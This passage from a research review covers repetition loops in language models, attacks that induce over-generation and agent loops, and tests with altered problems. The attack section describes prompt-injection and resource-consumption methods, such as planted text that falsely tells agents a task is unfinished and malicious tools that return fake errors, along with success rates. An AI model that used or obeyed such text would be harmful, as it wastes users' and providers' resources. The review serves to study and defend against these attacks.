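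These findings are all correlational. The researchers did not remove the "Wait" tokens or redirect attention to see whether the loop would still form, and a problem that the model cannot solve could cause both the repeated attempts and the loop. They trained simple classifiers that distinguished looping from normal internal states with over 99% accuracy, but anyone could spot the looping from the text. The earlier signs are more informative, and some loop detectors rely on them.

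### Why a model fails to repeat one word forever

Heavy attention to the start of a text causes some models to fail in the opposite way from looping. When asked to repeat a single word, they do so for a while and then write something unrelated.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the phenomenon to the way models recognise the first token. In LLaMA-2, attention heads in the first layer attend more to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has no predecessors, so the heads can attend only to the token itself, which gives it a distinctive internal mark. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values, and later layers then attend heavily to that token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and think it helps models write fluently.

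A long run of one word produces almost the same signal inside a model as that word alone at the start of a text. An attention head's output is a weighted average of the information it reads. If a head gives equal weight to 1,000 copies of "poem" and ten other tokens, 99% of the average comes from "poem", so the result is close to that for a single "poem" at the start. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. The model then treats the repeated words as first tokens, gives them far too much attention (making them "attention sinks") and drifts away from the task. A sink formed after 450 copies in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

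Part of this account has causal support. Switching off the responsible neurons greatly reduced the abnormal values for both the first token and the repeated ones. The researchers also wrote a correction that keeps the neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. The correction prevents the failure in their printed examples, but they give no success rate. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points. However, some words, such as "dust", never become sinks in LLaMA-2.

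Repetition therefore does not always become more stable as it continues, although the proof covers only a single repeated token, not a repeated sentence. A model can also leave one repetition and start another. In one example, LLaMA-1 went from repeating "poem" to writing a passage about the United States in the 19th century, and then repeated sentences from that passage.

### Training a model to copy less

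Switching off part of a finished model cannot show whether the part was necessary in the first place, because the rest of the network developed around it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text but is not trained to predict any token that an induction head could have predicted. If "Harry Potter" appears twice in a passage, for example, the model is not trained to predict the second "Potter". This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens, which shows how much of ordinary text can be predicted by copying.

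The researchers compared a HAPAX model with an ordinary one. Both had a billion parameters and were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads matched repeated text very strongly at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. To see whether the HAPAX model could still learn from examples, the researchers gave both models 34 tasks in which they had to work out the answer. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask for the capital of Egypt. In a stricter version, the correct answer never appeared among the examples.

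| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks, standard version | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, strict version | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard version | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, strict version | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The drop in copying came from which tokens the HAPAX model ignored. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still scored 93.5% on the repeated sequences at that stage. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on them was 66% below the ordinary model's.

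In-context learning survived much better than copying. The HAPAX model led in the strict version partly because of how the test is built. When a task has only a few possible answers, the strict version's examples show only wrong ones, so a model that copies them does badly. The standard version has the opposite bias, since a model can sometimes get the right answer by copying it from the examples. Overall, the two models seem about equally good at working out a rule, though both were wrong on most items.

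However, the HAPAX model was worse than the ordinary model at nearly all tasks that require picking an answer out of the prompt, such as returning the first word of a list. It was also worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 training steps, its average loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third as much probability as the ordinary model did.

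The HAPAX result is the best evidence against a necessary trade-off between looping less and learning patterns, because the intervention is causal and reduced copying without a comparable loss in learning from examples. It does not show that a model can do without induction heads, since a few weak ones remained. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, but nobody has trained a large reasoning model this way. The main tests also measured copying from a prompt, so it is unclear how far HAPAX would reduce loops in long chains of thought, especially loops that begin when the model fails to find the next step. A model that copies poorly would also struggle with names, quotations and code, where exact repetition is often correct.

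## Experiments that induce loops on purpose

Contest problems, long lists and contradictory puzzles unintentionally send some models into loops. An attacker looks for inputs that reliably cause loops, or at least make a system work far longer than its task requires. Whether this amounts to paralysis depends on what the attacker controls, what limit ends the run and who pays for the extra work.

### What an attacker gains

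A resource consumption attack makes a language model do more work, whereas most attacks target the content of the output, for example to extract private data. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the provider can then serve fewer requests at a higher cost, while users face delays, unreliable access and larger bills. If the run reaches its step limit before the model has answered, the user also gets no result. In a self-driving car, the delay matters more than the bill, and the survey cites attacks that slow a car's perception by making it detect or track extra objects.

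The attacker does not necessarily profit from these attacks. Someone who sends a costly prompt to a service that charges by the token pays for the output. The attack makes more sense against a free or flat-rate service, or when the attacker plants text that someone else's agent will read. LeechHijack, one attack in the survey, benefits the attacker more directly because it covertly runs the attacker's own computing jobs through another person's agent.

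In 2021, before today's chatbots, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs built to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such inputs slowed systems like Microsoft Translator. Later attacks on translation programs made tiny changes to the input text to delay the token that marks the end of a sentence, which could push the output towards its maximum length.

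Zhang and colleagues sort the effects of these attacks by whether the output still serves the task and whether it is still heading towards an end. In what they call overthinking, the output stays relevant and the model can stop normally, but the model writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, the task or the usual tendency to finish no longer reliably controls the output, as when a model repeats itself or several agents keep setting each other off. Only drift resembles a trap, but the length of an output does not show which of the two has occurred, and an answer that begins as overthinking can turn into a loop.

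### Making a language model run on

In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a short piece of added text can lengthen a model's output. Their attacker knows how the model divides text into tokens and can send it text and read its output, but cannot see its internals. The over-generation factor is output length divided by the model's context window, so an output of 8,192 tokens from a model with a 4,096-token window has a factor of 2. A run counts as a stall if it reaches the token limit without producing a stop token.

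In their stronger attack, a small network learns by trial and error to write openings that the model will continue for as long as possible. The researchers trained this network against Llama-2-7B only, then tried it on four models, with 1,000 runs each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. For comparison, they ran the same models without the added text.

| Model | Average output without attack | Average output with attack | Stalls without attack | Stalls with attack |
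|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 tokens | 8,342 tokens | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 tokens | 2,055 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 tokens | 11,061 tokens | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 tokens | 3,113 tokens | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The attack worked even better on Phi-3-mini than on the model it was trained against, raising Phi-3-mini's average time per run from 49 to 220 seconds. All four models wrote more, but only two stalled more often, so longer output alone does not show that a model is trapped. Llama-2-13B-chat wrote more than five times as much, yet none of its runs reached the limit. Pythia's average output nearly doubled, but it stalled less often.

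The researchers recorded only the length of these outputs, so even the 46% for Phi-3-mini is not a loop rate. A stalled run may have been repeating one sentence or wandering from topic to topic. In addition, Llama-2-7B and Pythia are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer a request and stop, so it is hard to say how long their output should have been.

Manu and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, an evolutionary search that keeps the short prompts with the longest outputs and recombines them. On Phi-3-mini, 25.2% of the resulting outputs were at least twice as long as the context window, compared with 9.4% for prompts that openly asked for endless text, 5.2% for a few random words and 1.0% for ordinary instructions. The search's advantage was much less clear on the other two models, although the researchers write that it beat every comparison on all three. On Llama-2-7B,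 4.5% of outputs reached twice the window with the search and 4.6% with random words. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the figures were 7.7% and 5.8%, but the average over-generation factor was slightly lower with the search (0.49 against 0.50).

The over-generation factor is a poor measure of harm across models with different context window sizes. The GPT-4o answers that Hammouri and colleagues recorded reached the service's length limit, but they had a factor of only 0.03 because the model's window is so large.

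Yu and colleagues searched for inputs that make models repeat themselves. They tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at temperature 0 and with an output limit of 2,000 tokens. They chose this limit because more than 99.7% of the responses in a large collection of real chatbot conversations are shorter. Their inputs were short strings of random tokens, and an evolutionary search favoured strings that led to long outputs in which the model's next-token probabilities kept resembling earlier ones. An attacker using this search would need access to those probabilities, which not every service provides.

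Instead of a success rate, the researchers report how many attempts it took on average to find one input that made the model run to the limit:

| Model | Evolutionary search | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 10.1 | 20.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 170.4 | 684.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 120.9 | 1,716.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 163.1 | 935.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 551.7 | None in 5,000 |
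| GPT-4o | 1,136.8 | None in 5,000 |

Across all eight models, the search needed 272 attempts on average and random strings needed 1,679. The average for random strings counts each failure on the two GPT models as a success at attempt 5,000, so it understates the advantage of searching.

About one random string in five makes Gemma-2, the weakest model, run to the limit, so an attacker hardly needs a method. Nobody is likely to find such a string for GPT-4o by accident, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it for as long as the model and its settings stay the same.

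The researchers read 100 of these outputs from each model, and all of them repeated very similar content until the limit, which they give as 4,000 tokens in this part of the work. A request for a long story produced about 400 tokens. In the open models, the pattern of active neurons also matched earlier patterns much more closely once the repetition began. Every loop ended at the limit, so each one wasted about as much computation as a single very long answer. The attempt counts do not measure how often the same strings would work with ordinary sampling.

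The loops show that a model's behaviour is poorly controlled on inputs far from anything it was trained on, which fits Hammouri and colleagues' explanation for fixed points. They are not evidence of brittleness, because a string of random tokens is not a slightly altered question and has no right answer.

An attack can make a reasoning model's chain of thought much longer without changing its answer. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, added decoy problems to the outside material that a model reads before it answers. The model still gave the expected answer, but the number of reasoning tokens rose by a factor of up to 27 on questions about current facts, 46 on questions about a given passage and 12 on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning. In initial tests with coding agents, it rose by a factor of up to 12.7.

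These factors are maximums, and they depend heavily on how much the model would normally write. If a simple question normally takes 200 reasoning tokens, a factor of 46 raises that to 9,200, which many reasoning models also use on a hard mathematics problem. A task that already needs 10,000 tokens could not grow by the same factor under a limit of 30,000. The extra tokens cost money, but the model is overthinking in the survey's sense rather than stuck, because it reaches the expected answer and stops.

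### Misleading an agent about whether it has finished

An agent's run usually consists of many separate outputs that each end normally, so an attacker can instead target how the agent decides that its task is done. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe several ways agents make this decision. Some ask their language model whether the task is complete. Others stop when the model gives a final answer or no longer requests a tool. A few rely on an outside check, such as a set of software tests. Without an outside check, the decision depends on how the model interprets everything in its context, including web pages and documents written by strangers. An attacker who can place text there can distort the agent's judgement of its progress without access to the model.

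The first experiments were cruder. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to repeat its previous action. They ran 144 test cases in an emulator where a second language model simulated the agent's tools. They also tried to confuse the agents by paraphrasing the request, swapping letters for similar-looking characters, and appending meaningless text optimised on another model. The table shows the share of tasks that failed.

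| Model behind the agent | No attack | Instruction to repeat | Paraphrase | Swapped characters | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% | 14.2% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 20.0% |

The columns show that small distortions of the wording did almost nothing, and that meaningless text had a sizeable effect only on Claude-2. The agents looped when the added sentence was a clear instruction, because they understood it and obeyed it. On the question of brittleness, their weakness lay in deciding which instructions to follow, not in sensitivity to small changes.

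The loops in these tests were finite because the added instruction asked for a fixed number of repetitions, and the software stopped any agent that reached its maximum number of iterations. A run counted as a failure if the agent itself classified the task as unsolved at the end. The researchers checked these classifications by hand only in a random sample.

The attack was also much less effective when the instruction was placed where an outsider could put it. The researchers built two working agents, one for handling email and one for analysing spreadsheets, and neither failed any test task without an attack. When the instruction was in the user's own request, the email agent failed 90% of the time and the spreadsheet agent 85%, but a user who did this would mostly harm their own task. When the instruction came in an email or a spreadsheet file, the failure rates were 20% and 0%. An email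 telling the agent to carry out an irrelevant action succeeded in 60% of cases, so outsiders could misdirect this agent more easily than they could make it loop. After a successful attack, the agent carried out ten new instructions normally, even with the attack still in its conversation history.

LoopTrap assumes an attacker who can plant text in something the agent will read and knows what kind of task the agent has, but cannot see its instructions or follow the run. The planted text makes the work seem incomplete rather than ordering the agent to repeat anything. The agent then goes on searching and checking after it could have answered. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this on agents built around eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. They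 simulated the tools, so differences between live websites could not affect the number of steps.

The researchers first wrote ten kinds of misleading text by hand. Some gave false reports of progress, some appealed to authority or to the effort already spent, some demanded further checks, and others used praise or invented scores to encourage the agent to continue. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without an attack. Praise had the largest effect (2.71 times), and circular requirements, in which each part of the task depends on another part, had the smallest (1.99 times). Of the ten kinds, circular requirements most resemble the paradoxes that disable machines in fiction. On the agent built around Kimi-K2-Thinking, they shortened the runs to 0.89 times their normal length.

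The effect also depended on whether the agent could tell that it had the right answer. A fake official requirement to verify everything made runs 3.58 times as long on questions about technology but only 1.68 times as long on mathematics. Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the objective checks available in mathematics. This suggests that agents are most vulnerable on tasks where a person would also find it hard to say when the research is complete.

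They then automated the attack with a system that adapts the text to each agent and task and learns from failed attempts. This raised the average to 3.57 times as many steps as normal and 3.93 times as many tokens. The average for steps ranged from 2.49 times normal for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31 times for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also mention a peak of 25 times as many steps, but their detailed results are averages, so it is unclear how many runs came close to that.

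They count an attack as successful if the agent takes more than twice as many steps as usual, and they report success in 86.3% of cases. In each of those cases, the system found at least one text that worked on that agent and task within 20 rounds of up to three attempts each. After five rounds, the figure was 79%. An attacker with a single chance would do worse. The system also analysed what the agent did in each failed attempt, which an outsider could do only with a copy of the agent to practise on.

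The runs that Xu, Zhu and colleagues print in full show what the extra steps look like. In one task, GPT-4o had to find which two capitals in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, are farthest apart. It took 7 steps when it ignored the planted text and 24 when it followed a more effective version. It spent most of the extra steps searching one website after another for a table of distances, then calculated the distances from coordinates and finished. In both runs it answered Indonesia and the Philippines, which is wrong because Jakarta is farther from the capital of Myanmar than from Manila. On a question about baseball statistics, GPT-4o took 10 steps instead of 5 and again gave the same answer in both runs.

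In both examples, the agent itself eventually judged the task complete. The runs had a step budget, but the averages do not show how often agents reached it. The attack clearly wastes work, but the name LoopTrap overstates these results. An average of 3.57 times as many steps is what one would expect from overly thorough agents, and most would have needed to run far longer to count as trapped.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools is in a significantly stronger position than one who can only add text to a page the agent reads. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that leads an agent to call it repeatedly and write a long output each time. This is an action loop, but the agent usually still completes the user's task, and the damage is the cost of the extra calls and output.

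A tool can also cause repetition with false error messages. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes an attack that blocks the agent's request and reports a timeout, with advice to try again. Retrying is the sensible response to a real timeout. The researchers sent between one and four of these errors per task, so the attacker determined the number of errors, not a flaw in the agent's reasoning. An attacker who blocked every request could stop the task from ever being completed, but this would work just as well against an ordinary program without a language model.

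### Effects on other users and commercial systems

None of these experiments measured whether an attack slowed the service for other users, since testing this on a public service would harm real customers. The strongest sense of "paralysed" therefore has no direct evidence behind it. For a rough estimate of what an attacker would need, suppose that normal answers average 400 tokens and that the service cuts every answer off at 2,000. If one request in a hundred is an attack that runs to the limit, the service has to generate 4% more tokens in total. If one in five is, it has to generate 80% more. With a limit in place, the attacker therefore needs a large share of all requests to do serious damage, as in an ordinary attack that floods a website with traffic.

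A service with little spare capacity could fail sooner. Zhang and colleagues mention that heavy demand and underestimated computing needs disrupted service when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched. The disruptions involved no attacker or loop, but they show that long chains of thought can exhaust a provider's capacity when enough people request them at once.

Loops can also spread from one agent to another. *Breaking Agents* assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent, which then sent its results to a second. The attack made the second agent loop in 30% of cases when both were email agents, and in 80% when a spreadsheet agent sent its results to an email agent. The spreadsheet agent had resisted every instruction hidden in its files, but it could still pass on the attack when the attacker controlled it. The survey describes a related attack, CORBA, in which prompts copy themselves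 from agent to agent. In such a case, limiting each agent's steps separately may not cap the total bill.

The evidence on commercial systems is mixed. Yu and colleagues made GPT-4o loop, and LoopTrap lengthened runs on several commercial models, so these attacks also work beyond small open models. But LoopTrap tested the models in agents built for the study, with three different designs and simulated tools. It did not attack any company's finished agent, which would have its own instructions, spending limits and monitoring. The newest models it tested date from around the beginning of 2026.

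The gap is wider for attacks that cause real loops. Zhang and colleagues observe that most of this research requires access to a model's internals, which makes commercial systems hard to study, especially for unbounded drift. Zhang and colleagues list ThinkTrap, which searches for inputs that prolong a model's output, as an attack that needs no inside access, but according to *From Shield to Target*, the inputs it finds are specific to one model and do not transfer to systems whose internals are hidden. Both descriptions could be true if an attacker can find a working input by querying a particular service but cannot use it elsewhere. The attacker would then have to repeat the search for every service, and possibly after each update to the model.

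## Tests with altered and unfamiliar problems

Altered tests measure how a system copes with ordinary variation, which successful attacks reveal little about. They compare a model's results on a familiar problem with its results on a changed version. Some changes, such as new names or numbers, don't change the solution method, so a model that has learned the method should do just as well. Other changes look equally small but make the old method wrong. A model that fails only on these may be applying a familiar pattern without checking whether it still fits.

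### One problem, changed by a few words

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem in which three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose the three people. Ten of these groups sit in a row, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. With twelve people at the table, the same steps would give 12/220 = 3/55.

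In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in a row, but now with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three people in order. Of these, 20 qualify, because there are ten choices for the person in the middle and two ways to order the neighbours. The answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

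In one attempt at the altered problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly, but then concluded that all three people must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts. The researchers attribute three of the ten mistakes to this return to the old problem. The other seven had different causes, so a wrong answer to an altered problem does not by itself show that a model was reciting a pattern.

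### Altered mathematics problems

Most earlier tests of this kind, including GSM-Symbolic (2024), changed numbers and other details that do not affect the method. Huang and colleagues also made changes that do, using 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple variation of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard variation, which it does not. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure that every answer changed. The 18 models tested were not allowed to run programs, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems. The table shows results for half of the models.

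| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
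| MAmmoTH2 8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |

Simple changes lower most of these models' scores little or not at all. In an earlier test, also based on MATH, Srivastava and colleagues found relative drops of 58% to 80% in a different set of models, the best of which was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues take the difference as a sign of progress.

MetaMath is the exception, and its results illustrate contamination, which means that test problems, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. The 279 problems came from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 5% of those from the test part. Its score on the training problems fell to 7% after a simple change to them, so it had apparently learned those particular problems and little of the method.

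Hard changes lowered every model's score by 5 to 32 points, but part of this drop came from the problems being harder, not from brittleness. The annotators had to write problems that need deeper understanding and harder techniques, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these changes make the problems more complex.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They judged that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorised methods or assumptions. o1-mini failed about a fifth of the set despite solving the easier versions, so memorisation would explain roughly 8 of the 16 points it lost. With so few errors examined, the true share could be much lower or higher. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution can hurt its performance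 on the hard version, because it may miss the difference and follow the example.

### Familiar objects with the wrong count

When the task is to count to five, there is less concern that altering a problem makes it harder. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked vision language models, which are language models that also accept pictures, to count the altered part. They used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and all five identified the original subjects and counted their parts without error.

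| Subject | Typical change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird or a fifth on a mammal | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
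| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.9% |

The average over all seven subjects is 17%. The questions about illusions have only two possible answers and include unaltered illusions, so scoring 51% on them is no better than guessing. Without those questions, the average is 11%.

Poor visual perception explains some of the errors. The models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, possibly because birds have thinner legs, and people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. But if poor perception were the only problem, the wrong answers should vary, and these models gave the usual number 76% of the time. On questions such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, and similar ones about the other subjects, the models were right only 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

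Further experiments also suggest that prior knowledge causes the errors. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, and writing the subject's name in the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. A simple classifier could identify the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers. The encoders' output therefore contained the leg count, and the language part probably overrode it. Outsiders can run this test only on open models, so applying the result to the five commercial models is an inference.

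The patterned grids show that the misleading pattern doesn't have to come from training. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, in which the number of dots or strokes in each cell rises steadily towards the centre. When models miscounted the one cell that broke this pattern, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit it.

These results are among the best evidence that learned patterns can cause brittleness, since the knowledge that makes the models perfect on ordinary pictures seems to produce their errors on altered ones. In two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the usual number about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. But two models trained to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% accuracy, about twice that of the five leading models. How brittle a model is therefore depends on what it was trained to do, and training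 can improve its ability to count what is actually in a picture.

Neither asking the models to double-check nor showing them examples of five-legged pumas helped much. For models that reason before replying, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate up to a peak of about 40%, after which accuracy fell. The decline may have occurred because too much reasoning hurts accuracy, or because the most confusing pictures led to the longest reasoning. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later, failed in similar ways. Results on this test don't seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026.

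### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Both of these tests compare a familiar item with a variation. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead made puzzles longer step by step, and the resulting dispute shows how much can go wrong in such a test. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because reasoning models did worse on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. This suggested that the older problems had entered the training data.

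The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. A program checked every move.

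Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 beat their non-reasoning versions on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks, and giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

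Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that these results mainly reflected the design of the experiments. Lawsen was right that the original experiments had counted failures on impossible puzzles against the models, since a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version, but point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

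Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the solution for 12 disks, and perhaps 13. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40, long before length became an issue.

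However, success rates can collapse steeply without a sudden loss of ability. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks (31 moves), 8% with eight disks and 0.003% with ten. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for tokens. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling but none at temperature 0, so randomness in choosing tokens is not the main cause of failure. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

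Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a few trials nearly all of the answers were correct. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. The correct programs are compatible with the models' failure to solve the puzzle step by step, because the models can reproduce the method but cannot reliably carry out hundreds of steps themselves. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm made no difference.

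An independent replication supports parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed any problem with output length. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. Solving the 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but the solution is easy to find because the boat can repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three. Their solutions are shorter but harder to find, because few sequences of moves work.

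These experiments measure endurance more than brittleness, because adding disks isn't a small or irrelevant change. Comparing performance across puzzles is more relevant to brittleness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them. Lawsen attributes the difference to the Tower of Hanoi requiring almost no choice at each step. Nobody has examined the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

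When the models failed, they seldom got stuck. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, then made more, and at step 63 announced that all the disks had arrived, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. Loops did appear when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns moving the disks. The pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution. Each copy could see the latest moves and had a shared memory, so missing information alone does not explain the loops.

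### A smaller gap or a higher score

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that image models that did better on data like their training data usually did better under distribution shift too, when the data differed from what they were trained on. They tested a wide range of models on photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, among others, and the two kinds of accuracy were strongly correlated. This is evidence against the claim that strong pattern learning makes systems brittle in general, because if it did, the best models on familiar data should be among the worst on shifted data.

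A better model can still lose more accuracy when problems are altered. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 65% and another from 95% to 75%. The second loses more, 20 points against 15, but it is still right more often on the altered problems. Someone choosing a system for new conditions should care more about that score than about the gap. The gap helps in judging how far a test score overstates what a system can do elsewhere.

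The results from Huang and colleagues show that the gap between a model's scores on original and altered problems can be misleading. o1-mini and Claude 3 Opus each lost between 15 and 16 points on the hard variations, but o1-mini still scored 78.5% on them, while Claude 3 Opus scored 26.5%. MAmmoTH2 lost the least of all 18 models, 5 points, because its original score was so low. Across the 18 models, the correlation between scores on the original problems and the hard variations is 0.97. The hard variations are partly just harder problems, so this is weaker evidence than a test with variations as difficult as the originals would provide, but it doesn't support the idea that skill on familiar problems lowers performance on altered ones.

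Miller and colleagues, however, found weaker correlations for some artificial changes to photographs and for a task that involves classifying tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative when training labels contain errors and the data have many irrelevant features. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to use the irrelevant features. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data, but it can cause errors when those features change. Shortcuts can have the same effect by making a model rely less on the features that matter. The researchers also prove a lower limit on a linear classifier's error under shift, and the conditions in their proof indicate when to expect high error.

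The altered pictures may be another exception, since the larger open models did worse on them. The results for the five commercial models do not show whether this is so, because all five scored 100% on the original pictures and so did not differ in their skill with familiar ones.

### Games with unknown rules

Altered problems stay close to something a model has seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the change of format partly to experience with earlier versions, which used fixed puzzles. Even carefully built fixed puzzles can lose their value as a test once developers train models on material aimed at them.

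People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The score is not the share of games solved, though. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore hide some levels that the model solved slowly.

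The best score at release was 0.37%, which the foundation later revised to 0.50%. Scores rose quickly over the following months. The table gives results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. Under the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The dates are those of the reports or ARC Prize's entries.

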